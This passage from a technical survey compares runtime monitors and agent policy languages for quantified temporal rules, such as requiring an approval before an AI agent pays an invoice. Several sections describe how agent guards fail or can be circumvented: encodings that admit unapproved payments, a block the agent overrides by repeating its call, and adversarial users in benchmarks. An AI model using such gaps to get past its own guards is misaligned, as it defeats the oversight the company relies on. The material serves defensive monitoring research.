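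Reger and colleagues compared MarQ with three other tools on four rules. MarQ was the fastest on two and the second fastest on the other two. None of the four rules alternates quantifiers. They also timed the publisher rule, which does alternate them, but only to compare its two versions. On 200,000 events, MarQ took 355 milliseconds with ∀p ∃s and 37 milliseconds without the existential quantifier.

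The 2014 competition for runtime verification tools provides better evidence. *First international Competition on Runtime Verification* (Bartocci 2017), its final report, gives the times for each rule. One rule for finished logs, with the quantifiers ∃r1 ∀r2, requires that some rover (a robot vehicle) has pinged every other known rover and received a reply from each. Three other rules contain an embedded "there exists" when written in temporal logic, and two of these are the banking and business report rules from Basin and colleagues.

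| Rule | MarQ | MonPoly | StePr | RiTHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rover has reached all others | 0.59 s | 353 s | 2.20 s | 0.04 s |
| An employee authorised each large transaction | 0.25 s | 1.33 s | 96 s | no result |
| The accountant's manager approved each report | 0.29 s | 33.5 s | 21.4 s | no result |
| Data reached one database only via another | 1,537 s | 331 s | 947 s | no result |

MonPoly monitors first-order temporal logic, StePr processes logs as streams, and RiTHM checks a simpler temporal logic and can use several processors at once. Every tool that produced a result gave the correct verdict.

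The rover result shows that MarQ can handle real alternation, but the trace had only 9,756 events. The second and third rules are weaker tests of alternation, because an unquantified variable can stand for the employee or the manager. MarQ did badly on the last rule, which allows data into a third database only if somebody inserted it into a second one within the previous minute. On a 14 GB log, MarQ used about 5.9 GB of memory and MonPoly used 16 MB, probably because MonPoly can discard an insertion after a minute, whereas MarQ keeps accumulating bindings. Each team also wrote the rules in its own tool's language, so the times partly depend on how well it wrote them.

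The rover rule, whose patterns are ping(r1, r2) and ack(r2, r1), also shows how a derived domain can leave out a value. In one of Bartocci's examples, rover B pings A and C and gets replies from both, and then D pings B. No rover has pinged D and D has acknowledged nothing, so D is in r1's domain but not r2's. Without a correction, B would count as the leader although it never contacted D. The rule therefore includes a "Join" statement that gives both variables the same domain. In the dual control rule, u and v occupy the same place in the approve event, so their domains are already equal.

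MarQ came first over all the rules for finished logs with 339 points, ahead of MonPoly with 294. For monitoring Java programs, MarQ tied with JavaMOP.

According to the project's page, *QEA*, a company that wanted to use MarQ today would have to construct each automaton in Java code, because the tool has no rule language of its own. The page describes the project as still in development, but a software catalogue, gitmoss.fyi's *QEA* (2025), lists it as not maintained and last updated in 2019.

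### Translating automata into rules

Rule systems are another way to monitor events with data. The monitor keeps a set of facts, such as "Ann has approved i1", and rules add or remove facts when an event arrives. In *From Parametric Trace Slicing to Rule Systems*, Reger and Rydeheard (2018) translated quantified automata into rule systems to find out how the two approaches differ in handling data. They implemented the translation in Scala.

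A QEA derives its domain of approvers from the trace automatically, whereas the author of a rule system has to write the rule that records each new approver. Writing that rule takes more work, but it makes an empty set of approvers easier to notice.

The translation covers only universal quantifiers, and there is no known general way to extend it to existential ones. Even the voter rule is hard to write by hand as a rule system. The known solution records every membership, candidacy and ranking, then works out the answer when a special event marks the end of the trace. An agent's log may have no natural end, but for the batch rule, the event paybatch(b) could trigger the same calculation.

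## Writing the rule in first-order temporal logic

A quantified event automaton has all its quantifiers in front. First-order temporal logic also allows quantifiers inside "always" and "since", and their placement affects the verdict when approvals can lapse.

### When the approver changes between payments

Suppose a company's log does not number its payments, and pay(i) means that the agent pays an instalment on invoice i. The rule that some approval must stand at every payment has an embedded quantifier:

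□ ∀i ( pay(i) → ∃u ( ¬revoke(u, i) S approve(u, i) ) )

Moving "there exists" to the front gives a different rule:

∀i ∃u □ ( pay(i) → ( ¬revoke(u, i) S approve(u, i) ) )

The trace approve(ann, i1), pay(i1), revoke(ann, i1), approve(bob, i1), pay(i1) satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, because neither person's approval is in effect at both payments.

As with the automaton, payment numbers repair the prefix version:

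∀p ∀i ∃u □ ( pay(p, i) → ( ¬revoke(u, i) S approve(u, i) ) )

The repair works because each payment number p occurs at only one position, so "always" has only that position to test. If the agent resubmits p1 after Ann's revocation and Bob's approval, the same number occurs twice and the false alarm returns.

The two forms agree if approvals never lapse, even without payment numbers. With "once" in place of "since", anyone who approved i1 before its first payment still counts as an approver at every later payment. The position of the quantifier therefore matters only for rules under which a witness can expire, for example through revocation or a time limit.

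Numbering the triggering events does not always help. Suppose a supervisor must be on duty at every moment between the opening of a batch and its payment. Let duty(u) stand for ¬leave(u) S arrive(u), and let open(b) mean that the agent opens batch b:

□ ∀b ( paybatch(b) → ( ( ∃u duty(u) ) S open(b) ) )

Consider a trace with a change of shift:

1. arrive(ann)
2. open(b1)
3. include(b1, i1)
4. arrive(bob)
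5. leave(ann)
6. paybatch(b1)

Only Ann is on duty at position 3 and only Bob at position 5. The rule holds, but moving ∃u in front of "since" would require one supervisor to be on duty throughout. Giving each batch its own number doesn't help, because the witness changes within a single batch. Rules like this fall outside the prefix fragment that Reger and Rydeheard showed how to slice, although a QEA can simulate some embedded quantifiers with its unquantified variables.

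### Evaluating a rule with tables

MonPoly handles embedded quantifiers by treating a rule as a database query whose result it updates at every event. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) introduced the algorithm, and *Monitoring Metric First-Order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) describes it in full. The logic is called "metric" because its temporal operators can have time limits.

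For each part of the formula, the monitor computes a table of the bindings that make it true at the current position. The table has one column per free variable, meaning a variable that no quantifier in that part binds. Larger parts get their tables from smaller ones through standard database operations, which Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, set out:

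| Formula | Operation on the tables |
|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | Join: combine rows that agree on all shared columns |
| φ ∧ ¬ψ | Anti-join: keep the rows of φ that match no row of ψ |
| φ ∨ ψ | Union: put the rows of both tables together |
| ∃u φ | Projection: delete column u and any duplicate rows |

MonPoly searches for violations, so it evaluates the negation of the rule at each position. It also leaves out the outer ∀p ∀i, so that p and i remain as columns and identify the offending payment. For the payment rule with revocation, the query is

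pay(p, i) ∧ ¬∃u ( ¬revoke(u, i) S approve(u, i) )

Only the "since" part needs a memory. The monitor keeps one table of standing approvals and processes each event in four steps:

1. Delete the rows that match a current revocation.
2. Add a row for a current approval.
3. Copy the table without column u, which leaves the invoices with at least one standing approval.
4. Anti-join the current payment with this copy, and report any row that remains.

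Adding payment numbers and a sixth event to the earlier trace gives:

| Event | Standing approvals (u, i) | After deleting u | Violations (p, i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(ann, i1) | (ann, i1) | i1 | none |
| pay(p1, i1) | (ann, i1) | i1 | none |
| revoke(ann, i1) | empty | empty | none |
| approve(bob, i1) | (bob, i1) | i1 | none |
| pay(p2, i1) | (bob, i1) | i1 | none |
| pay(p3, i2) | (bob, i1) | i1 | (p3, i2) |

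The first two payments pass because Ann is a witness for the first and Bob for the second. The last event is a payment without a witness. Slicing with "full-binding" would miss it, but the anti-join catches it because no approval matches it.

In MonPoly's input language, the query is

pay(p,i) AND NOT (EXISTS u. ((NOT revoke(u,i)) SINCE approve(u,i)))

Omitting "EXISTS u" would make u a free variable, giving it the universal reading that causes slicing's false alarms. MonPoly rejects such a formula instead of raising alarms because, according to the guide by Basin and colleagues, an unapproved report would violate the rule once for every possible manager, and there are infinitely many. MonPoly accepts a formula only if its syntax checks can show that every intermediate table is finite, so authors sometimes have to rewrite a rule by hand.

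Memory use depends on the number of distinct values in the trace, not its length. If Ann approves i1 fifty times, the table still has one row for her. However, that row remains after the agent pays i1, because the formula allows further payments. Adding a limit such as 90 days to "since" lets the monitor delete old rows.

The position of ∃u also affects memory. Without revocations, ∃u ◆ approve(u, i) and ◆ ∃u approve(u, i) mean the same thing, but with the first, the monitor stores pairs of people and invoices. With the second, it removes the names before storing anything, which has the same effect as dropping the approver field from a slicing rule. If three people approve each of 5,000 invoices, the stored table shrinks from 15,000 rows to 5,000. With revocations, the monitor needs the names and can't save this space.

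### The batch rule as relational division

The stronger batch rule requires one person to have approved every invoice in the batch:

□ ∀b ( paybatch(b) → ∃u ∀i ( ◆ include(b, i) → ◆ approve(u, i) ) )

Finding the people who are paired with every item on a list is a standard database problem called relational division. The table above has no single operation for "for every", but "u approved every invoice" means the same as "there is no invoice that u did not approve", which can be expressed with joins, projections and anti-joins.

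The query first needs a finite list of candidates, since infinitely many conceivable people have missed some invoice. Anyone who approved a whole non-empty batch approved at least one of its invoices, so these people are enough:

- candidate(b, u) stands for ∃i ( ◆ include(b, i) ∧ ◆ approve(u, i) )
- gap(b, u) stands for ∃i ( candidate(b, u) ∧ ◆ include(b, i) ∧ ¬◆ approve(u, i) )

A batch payment then violates the rule if

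paybatch(b) ∧ ∃i ◆ include(b, i) ∧ ¬∃u ( candidate(b, u) ∧ ¬gap(b, u) )

Take again the batch b1 with invoices i1, i2 and i3, where Ann approved i1 and i2 and Bob approved i3. When the agent pays the batch, the tables contain:

| Step | Result for b1 |
|---|---|
| Find the candidates | ann, bob |
| Join candidates with the batch's invoices | six pairs of a person and an invoice |
| Anti-join with the approvals | (ann, i3), (bob, i1), (bob, i2) |
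| Delete the invoice column | ann, bob |
| Anti-join the candidates with this list | nobody |
| Anti-join the batch payment with the covered batches | violation: b1 |

If Ann had also approved i3 before the payment, the third step would leave only Bob's two missing invoices. Ann would remain after the fifth step, so the query would return no violation.

The condition ∃i ◆ include(b, i) keeps the rewritten query from reporting empty batches. The original rule permits them, since anyone has trivially approved all of zero invoices. Without the condition, the query would report them because they have no candidates.

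Tables avoid two difficulties of the batch automaton. They are the same whether include(b, i) or approve(u, i) comes first, so the query's author doesn't have to handle each order separately. They are also smaller. For the company with ten approvers and 5,000 invoices, the automaton could need 10 million bindings, while the tables hold at most 50,000 approval rows and, if each invoice belongs to one batch, 5,000 invoice rows. If the author also puts paybatch(b) inside the definitions of candidate and gap, the monitor combines people with invoices only for the batch that the agent is paying, which makes at most 250 combinations for a batch of 25 invoices.

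### Approval by the publisher's manager

In the business report rule by Basin and colleagues, the approver must have been the publisher's manager when approving. With x for the person who publishes, f for the report and m for the manager, the rule is

□ ∀x ∀f ( publish(x, f) → accountant(x) ∧ ◆[0,11) ∃m ( manages(m, x) ∧ approve(m, f) ) )

The interval [0,11) allows approvals from today back to ten days ago. Being an accountant and managing somebody are lasting states, which the formula derives from start and finish events with the same "since" pattern as a revocable approval:

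manages(m, x) stands for ¬finish(m, x) S start(m, x)

This works only if the personnel system writes sensible logs. Basin and colleagues assume that a start and its finish never happen at the same moment, that every finish follows a matching start, and that nobody starts the same role again before finishing it.

Suppose Eve manages Dan and approves report f1 on day 2. Fay replaces Eve on day 4, and Dan publishes the report on day 6. On day 2, the monitor joins the approval with the table of managers, which still contains the row (eve, dan). It then deletes Eve's name and stores only (dan, f1) with an age of zero days. Later changes of manager can't affect that stored row, so the rule allows Dan to publish on day 6. The row expires after day 12.

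To publish an updated f1 on day 20, Dan needs a new approval, which now has to come from Fay. The accountant and the report are the same as before, but the manager is different, so ∃m can't move to the front of the rule.

Deleting the manager's name saves space, but the join can add rows. If Eve manages twelve accountants, one approval by her creates twelve rows, one for each accountant who might later publish the report.

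Basin and colleagues timed a Java prototype on synthetic data, on a 1.4 GHz computer. The report rule and their rule for large bank transactions both alternate quantifiers:

| | Report rule | Transaction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step, about 110 events in the time window | 14.1 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Time per step, about 550 events in the time window | 39.4 ms | 10.4 ms |
| Average stored rows, about 110 events | 672 | 119 |
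| Average stored rows, about 550 events | 3,024 | 579 |

They attribute the report rule's longer delays to its states, each of which adds a "since" table. Delays of this size would hardly affect an agent that makes a few tool calls per second.

### Counting approvers and following delegations

Some agent rules, such as dual control with four approvers, are awkward to write with quantifiers alone. MonPoly can instead count each invoice's rows in the table of standing approvals and require at least four. Since a table never contains the same row twice, Ann counts once even if she approves an invoice twice. Invoices without any approval have no count, and the anti-join catches their payments as before.

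The same property can make sums wrong. In an example from the guide by Basin and colleagues, no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days, and Alice withdraws $6,000 twice, 20 days apart. Both withdrawals give the row (alice, 6000), so summing the rows would give only $6,000. The correct formula includes each event's position in its row, which keeps the two withdrawals distinct and gives $12,000. A spending limit for an agent needs the same precaution.

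Delegation chains of any length need a recursive definition, as in Datalog. Two monitors related to MonPoly, VeriMon and StaticMon, support recursion as long as the definition refers to itself only at strictly earlier positions. This suits delegation, because people must have authority before they can pass it on:

- Person u gains authority when the company appoints u.
- Person u also gains authority when w delegates to u, if w gained authority earlier.

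On the trace appoint(ann), delegate(ann, bob), delegate(bob, carol), the monitor records Ann, then Bob, then Carol as having authority. A payment rule can then require approval by someone who has gained authority through any number of delegations. For authority to lapse, the definition would also have to mention dismissals.

Errors in a monitor can be as harmful as errors in a rule. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved a monitoring algorithm correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated an executable program from the proof. They also used this program to find discrepancies in other monitors' output.

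### Storing bindings as decision diagrams

DejaVu is another monitor for first-order temporal logic, but it supports only past operators. *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, describes how it stores sets of bindings without listing their rows. DejaVu numbers values in order of appearance and writes the numbers in binary. It represents each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one bit after another and ends in 1 if the binding belongs to the set and in 0 otherwise. It merges identical parts of the graph and removes tests that don't affect the result.

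With two bits, Ann could be 00, Bob 01 and Carol 10. The set of Ann and Carol then needs only one test, whether the second bit is 0. Swapping the test's 0 and 1 results gives the complement, which contains 01 and 11, the code for people who have not appeared yet. DejaVu can therefore represent "everyone who has not revoked" directly, without MonPoly's restrictions on negation, although this set includes people the monitor has never seen.

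An existential quantifier removes a variable's bits from the diagram. Suppose there are two people and two invoices, so one bit encodes the person and another encodes the invoice. Ann is 0 and Bob is 1, and i1 is 0 and i2 is 1. Ann has approved i1 and Bob has approved i2, so the diagram gives 1 exactly when the two bits are equal. To evaluate ∃u, DejaVu sets the person's bit first to 0 and then to 1, and combines the two results with "or". The result is 1 for both invoices, since each has an approver.

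DejaVu's rule language has a short form for approvals that people can revoke. The expression [approve(u, i), revoke(u, i)) means the same as ¬revoke(u, i) S approve(u, i), so the payment rule becomes

∀p ∀i ( pay(p, i) → ∃u [approve(u, i), revoke(u, i)) )

The tool can also evaluate the batch rule as written, without a table of candidates. If batch b1 has three invoices, the code for people not yet seen fails the test because such a person has approved none of them. If the batch is empty, every code passes. The tool therefore gives the right verdict in both cases without the placeholder approver used in a QEA.

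In the worst case, a diagram for several variables grows with the product of the number of values each can take. According to the retrospective by Basin and colleagues, its size also depends on the order in which it tests the bits, which makes time and memory hard to predict. DejaVu can't compute sums or counts, so it is a poor choice for spending limits. Long runs accumulate many values, so *BDDs on the run* adds a method that automatically forgets values that can no longer affect the verdict.

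### Starting a submonitor for each value

Tables and diagrams handle all bindings together. A monitor can also start a separate submonitor whenever a quantified variable takes a new value. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) does this with "spawning automata". The parent combines the results of its submonitors as the quantifier requires, so for "there exists" one success is enough. A submonitor can start further submonitors when it reaches a quantifier inside its own part of the formula, so the method handles embedded quantifiers naturally, unlike classical slicing.

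Bauer and colleagues developed their logic for rules about Android apps. Each quantifier ranges only over the values in the current event, and the logic has "next" and "until" but no past operators, so it can't express the central payment rule in its usual form. When the agent makes a payment, the approver's name is not in the current event, and the logic has no operator for referring back to the approval.

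If the company logs the arrival of each invoice as receive(i), it can state the rule in terms of what happens after the arrival. The agent must not pay an invoice that has arrived until somebody approves it, and must never pay it if nobody does. When i1 arrives, the monitor starts a submonitor for i1. An approval of i1 by anyone satisfies the submonitor, and a payment of i1 before then violates it. This version misses payments of invoices that never arrived, so the company needs a second rule against those.

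The logic is better suited to duties about the future, such as the rule that somebody must eventually review every change an agent makes. Bauer and colleagues prove that no monitor can always detect a formula's verdict as soon as it becomes certain. Their monitor is sound, so its definite verdicts are correct, but it may fail to reach one. In their experiments, the monitor's size did not generally grow with trace length, though they also give formulas for which every monitor must grow.

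In *Parallelized Runtime Verification of First-order LTL Specifications*, Medhat, Joshi and colleagues (2014) also create submonitors from observed values, but they allow quantifiers only at the front of a formula. These quantifiers can include a number or a percentage, such as "at most three requests" or "at least 95% of connections". Monitoring ran on average seven times as fast on a graphics processor as on one processor core, and 1.75 times as fast as on several cores.

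The definitions of such quantifiers do not fit the payment rule "at least two approvers". The submonitor for Ann and i1 receives only events that contain both values, so it never receives a payment, which contains the invoice but not the approver. A later version of the work, *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics*, replaced the ordinary quantifier symbols with new ones and warned that the new ones need not behave like "for every" and "there exists".

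### Splitting the log between several machines

When a log is too large for one monitor, "data slicing" can divide it between several monitors that run in parallel. Each data slice is a complete trace with names and values, and an ordinary first-order monitor such as MonPoly checks the full formula on it, including its existential quantifiers. Despite the similar name, data slicing therefore handles existential variables differently from per-parameter slicing.

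The method assigns slices by the free variables of the violation query, which for the payment rule are p and i. It never divides the log by u. Suppose the rule also requires that the approver had authority, and a company has six machines. It could split the payment numbers into two groups and the invoices into three, or split only the invoices, into six groups:

| Event | Copies with 2 × 3 groups | Copies with 6 invoice groups |
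|---|---|---|
| pay(p1, i1) | 1 | 1 |
| approve(ann, i1) | 2 | 1 |
| revoke(ann, i1) | 2 | 1 |
| appoint(ann) | 6 | 6 |

The method sends each event to every machine whose check might depend on it. With two groups of payments, Ann's approval of i1 could support a payment in either group, so both machines responsible for i1 receive it. Her appointment names no invoice and could affect any machine's check, so all six receive it. Each machine can then search through every possible approver of its own invoices, which is why the method works with existential quantifiers. Per-parameter slicing would put Ann and Bob into separate slices and check each slice alone.

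The drawback is that some events must be copied to several machines. For the stronger batch rule, the query's only free variable is b. Each include(b, i) or paybatch(b) event goes to one machine, but approve(u, i) does not contain the batch, so it must go to all of them. If most events are approvals, adding machines helps little. The online version that Basin and colleagues describe in their retrospective measures how often each kind of event occurs and chooses the groups that need the fewest copies. It can change the groups while the monitor is running and also works with DejaVu on each machine.

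A finished log can also be split by time if neighbouring pieces overlap by at least the rule's time window. If approvals expire after ten days, each piece must include the ten days before it. Conditions such as "has authority" have no such limit, because the appointment that granted the authority may be years old.

Slicing can work on very large logs. In MonPoly's largest case study, its developers worked with Google to check rules on two years of logs containing over 26 billion events. They sliced the logs and ran MonPoly on each slice.

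### Comparisons and recent results

The 2014 competition is still the best direct comparison of tools on rules that alternate quantifiers. MarQ beat MonPoly on the banking and report rules but lost on the database rule. Later comparisons seldom test alternation separately. In the paper on *DejaVu*, the tool substantially outperforms a related one, but the benefit depends on how well the diagrams compress the data.

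*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) compares MonPoly with a prototype that handles events arriving out of order. MonPoly was up to a thousand times as fast on rules both could handle, but it needs events in order, which a company may not be able to guarantee if approvals and tool calls come from different servers. If a payment reaches MonPoly before its approval, the payment looks unauthorised.

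*A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) compares its proposed system with MonPoly on only one of the study's two rules, because MonPoly's restrictions on negation ruled out the other. MonPoly was faster than the basic form of the system, but the system became faster than MonPoly once it discarded history it no longer needed.

Recent work also goes beyond checking past events. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* uses the same logic to prevent or trigger actions. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, reason about all possible continuations of a trace. In their main example, an agent receives a stream of concert ticket offers and must keep the cheapest one bookmarked. If its owner expects it to end up with a particular €100 ticket, but it has correctly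 bookmarked one for €95, the monitor can immediately report that the expectation will fail, because the agent can never return to the more expensive ticket. MonPoly and DejaVu don't reason ahead in this way.

The method covers only formulas without quantifiers. The ticket rule needs none because the log always contains the current bookmark, so each new offer can be compared with the bookmark instead of with every earlier offer. A payment that any of several people may have approved has no single value to compare with, so the method doesn't cover the central rule unless the call includes the approver.

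## What current agent rule languages can express

MonPoly and DejaVu can express all five classes of authorization rule. Most of the languages researchers have designed for tool-using agents since late 2025 are less expressive. What they can express depends on where a rule may contain "there exists" and whether two conditions can refer to the same earlier event.

Where a language falls short, the fallback is again a lookup by trusted code.

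### One earlier event for each call

Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, has five predicates. Forall and Exists test the calls of a single tool, while Before, After and Seq relate the calls of two tools. The payment rule needs Before:

```
Before(pay(payment = p, invoice = i), True,
       approve(person = u, invoice = j), i == j)
```

Each payment needs an earlier approval of the same invoice, and the quantifiers range only over positions in the trace. The approver u needs no separate quantifier, because choosing an approve event also fixes u. Bob's late approval causes no false alarm, and a payment that nobody approved breaks the rule. Agent-C therefore handles single-event witnesses correctly.

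Bans are also easy. Seq requires that a call of one tool occurs somewhere before a call of another, so its negation forbids the combination. "Nobody approves an invoice they requested" becomes:

```
¬Seq(request(person = u, invoice = i), True,
     approve(person = v, invoice = j), u == v && i == j)
```

Shared witnesses are harder to express because the predicates don't nest. Before has two slots, each of which takes an event pattern and a constraint. A constraint can compare arguments, tool outputs and facts looked up from the tools' state, but it can't contain another Before or Seq. So the condition on the approval can refer to the payment but not to a third event, such as the approver's appointment or a revocation.

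Suppose approvers must be appointed before they approve anything. A rule writer might join two Before predicates with "and", one requiring an approval before each payment and the other an appointment before each approval. The combined rule is too strict. If Ann has been appointed and approves i1, and Bob then approves it without having been appointed, the payment is valid but Bob's redundant approval violates the second predicate. Kamath and colleagues warn about this effect. The stricter rule does no harm if the approval system already rejects approvals from people who haven't been appointed.

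### Why pairs of events do not make a chain

For longer sequences, Kamath and colleagues suggest joining Seq predicates. To require P, then P′, then P″, they ask for P before P′, P′ before P″, and P before P″. This encoding is wrong because the trace P′, P, P″, P′ satisfies all three conditions, although P, P′ and P″ never occur in that order.

In the accounting example, let P be the appointment, P′ the approval and P″ the payment:

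1. approve(ann, i1)
2. appoint(ann)
3. pay(p1, i1)
4. approve(ann, i1)

| Required pair | Positions that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| appoint before approve | 2 and 4 |
| approve before pay | 1 and 3 |
| appoint before pay | 2 and 3 |

Ann approved the invoice before her appointment gave her authority and again after the agent had paid, but she approved nothing in between. The encoding fails because each Seq can match a different approve event. Requiring the same approver and invoice doesn't help, since both approvals are by Ann and for i1. A gate would let the payment through at position 3, because a later approval could still complete the first pair.

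In a correct version, both comparisons must use the same variable for the approval, with positions r < s < t such that an appointment occurs at r, an approval at s and a payment at t. Agent-C cannot express this. Seq also requires the sequence to occur only once in the trace, so even a correct chain would not check every payment.

### Dual control with a fixed list of people

A company with a known list of approvers can express dual control without a predicate that refers to two earlier events. The rule checks, for each person x on the list, that somebody other than x approved the invoice. This holds for every x exactly when at least two people approved. If only Ann approved, the check fails for x = Ann. If Ann and Bob both approved, it succeeds for every x because at least one of them is not x.

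In Agent-C, this takes one Before predicate for each person on the list. The one for Ann is:

```
Before(pay(payment = p, invoice = i), True,
       approve(person = u, invoice = j), i == j && u != "ann")
```

Each predicate should also require u to be on the list, or a single approval by an outsider would satisfy them all. A list of ten approvers needs ten predicates. A rule that requires four different approvers needs one predicate for each group of three approvers that could be excluded, or 120 for a list of ten.

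Nothing similar works for the batch rule that requires one person to have approved every invoice. That rule relates the batch payment, each include event and each approval, but Before can relate only two of them.

### Agent-C on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial cases to each set, in which the user tries to get something the policy forbids, and repeated the experiments three times. Over all 199 tasks, the share of runs that followed the policy rose with Agent-C from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 (2025).

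These averages combine very different results for ordinary and hostile users. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93.0% of the ordinary retail tasks but only 23.5% of the adversarial ones. With Agent-C, Claude completed 80.5% of the ordinary retail tasks within the policy, up from 76.5%, so the guard did not make it less useful. On three smaller open-weight models, conformance averaged 37.8% without a guard, 82.3% with the older rule language AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C.

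The 100% result follows from the design, since Agent-C releases a call only if the extended trace can still satisfy the encoded rules. It is good evidence that the enforcement works, but weaker evidence that the encoding captures the English policy. For example, one retail rule allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but the published encoding accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer.

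The experiment did include a rule with a single-event witness. Before the agent can read an order, it must have looked up a user by email, and the result must match the order's owner. The airline's certificate rules need several looked-up facts about the same reservation. Agent-C can't connect those lookups in one predicate, so a state function has to connect them.

### Quantifiers over lists taken from the trace

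AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, has quantifiers. A formula can contain "for every x in D" or "there exists x in D" anywhere, including inside temporal operators and other quantifiers. D is a list of values, such as all invoice numbers in payment calls, that a small function extracts from the trace. The evaluator substitutes each value into the formula and checks every resulting copy.

The built-in predicates test the whole trace regardless of the current position, so Called(search) is true at every position if the agent calls the search tool at any time. This undermines the paper's own example, G(search → F cite), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". The formula is supposed to require a citation after every search. But if "search" and "cite" stand for the built-in Called predicates, a trace with a citation followed by a search also satisfies it, because both predicates are true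 at both positions.

Two obvious versions of the payment rule fail for related reasons:

| Attempt | Bad trace that it accepts |
|---|---|
| For every paid invoice i: CalledWith(approve, {invoice: i}) | pay(p1, i1), approve(ann, i1) |
| Before(approve, pay) | approve(ann, i1), pay(p1, i1), pay(p3, i3) |

The first accepts an approval that comes too late. The second compares only the first call of each tool, so one early approval covers every later payment. (AgentLTL's Before is a different predicate from Agent-C's, despite the name.)

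To express "earlier", the author has to handle positions explicitly. AgentLTL records the position of each call and lets authors define predicates of their own, so a correct version is:

∀c ∈ Payments ∃a ∈ Approvals ( SameInvoice(a, c) ∧ Earlier(a, c) )

Here c and a are recorded calls, and Earlier compares their positions. With predicates like these, AgentLTL can state all five classes. The batch rule becomes:

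∀c ∈ BatchPayments ∃u ∈ Approvers ∀d ∈ Inclusions ( InBatch(d, c) → ∃a ∈ Approvals Covers(a, u, d, c) )

InBatch(d, c) means that include event d put an invoice into the batch before payment c. Covers means that approval a came from u, concerns the invoice in d, and precedes c.

With 20 batch payments, 10 approvers, 500 included invoices and 1,500 approvals, expanding every quantifier produces 150 million copies of the innermost condition. An online monitor repeats the evaluation at each call. MonPoly avoids most of this work by joining only rows that agree on the invoice.

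### When an answer has nothing to check

Elkoussy and Perez tested quantifiers in an experiment on invented facts. Their rule requires every identifier, file path or number in an agent's answer to have appeared in some tool output. An item's witness is an output that contains it, so this is a single-event witness rule about answers instead of payments.

Three models answered 160 questions about where 16 Python projects define particular functions and classes. Each model ran twice with an ordinary prompt and twice with a strict one, which told it to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. This gave 1,917 valid traces. Answers that were both correct and grounded in tool outputs did not exceed 4.1% for any combination of model and prompt. The larger models often gave the right answer without retrieving it, presumably from memory.

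With the strict prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed the grounding rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the new passes were refusals. The rule applies to every identifier in an answer, so a refusal passes automatically because it contains none. The share of answers that were both grounded and correct rose only from zero to 3.4%.

Adding "there exists an identifier in the answer" would make refusals fail, even when the agent should refuse, so it is better to count answers with no identifiers separately. The payment rule is also true of an agent that never pays anything, but this is harmless because such an agent makes no unapproved payments.

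AgentLTL's larger experiment tested enforcement using rules without quantifiers. For each task, the researchers generated constraints from a correct run, such as a fixed order of tools or exact arguments. Blocking a call with a warning raised the compliance score for five of seven models. The agent can override this kind of block by immediately repeating the same call, which is reasonable for workflow advice but unacceptable for a payment gate.

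### Stored values instead of quantifiers

ContrAgent, the system presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), instead uses temporal logic without quantifiers. Its formulas combine predicates evaluated on the current call and the session's stored data. Values needed later go into named context keys, and the predicate Match tests whether an argument equals the value under a key.

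ContrAgent offers two ways to write the payment rule. The first considers only the order of tools and follows the paper's own rule for refunds:

(¬Call(pay) U Call(approve)) ∨ G ¬Call(pay)

The second assumes that the code feeding the monitor stores each newly approved invoice under the key "approved":

G ( Call(pay) → Match(invoice, approved) )

Interleaved approvals of two invoices defeat both:

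| Event | Value stored | Order only | Stored value | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve(ann, i1) | i1 | | | |
| approve(bob, i2) | i2 | | | |
| pay(p1, i1) | i2 | allow | block | allow |
| pay(p2, i2) | i2 | allow | allow | allow |
| pay(p3, i3) | i2 | allow | block | block |

The first formula allows every payment after the first approval, including the unapproved p3. The second blocks p1, because Bob's approval overwrote Ann's. Blocking an approved payment is safer than allowing an unapproved one, but an agent that handles several invoices at once would run into this error constantly.

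A separate key for each invoice would solve the problem, but formulas can refer only to keys that the author named in advance. If there are only a few known invoices, the company can write a contract for each one. Otherwise, the code around the monitor has to keep the full list and again look up whether to store "approved" or "not approved" for the current call. ContrAgent's counter for approve calls can't enforce dual control either, because it also counts repeated approvals by one person and approvals of other invoices.

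In return, the checks are fast, and the results are good where the rules suit the language. ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo. Xiao and colleagues also ran it on SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The share of forbidden tasks that the agent did not carry out rose from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%.

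An analysis of tau2-bench encoded 37 policy rules that a monitor can decide from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out rules that need facts from the database. This choice probably excluded the certificate rules with shared witnesses.

### A separate history for each invoice

MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, avoids the overwriting problem by tracking each entity separately. An entity can be an invoice, or a combination of values such as the two ends of a journey. If v stands for an invoice, the payment rule is:

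G ( paid(v) → O approved(v) )

The operator O means "once in the past". The rule applies to every v and omits the approver's name, so the result is the same as dropping the name before slicing by invoice. Unlike slicing, MENTOR keeps events about other invoices in the sequence as empty steps, so two distant events never look adjacent.

Making the approver part of the entity would bring back the false alarm. If v were a pair of a person and an invoice, the rule would have to hold for every such pair, including Bob and i1.

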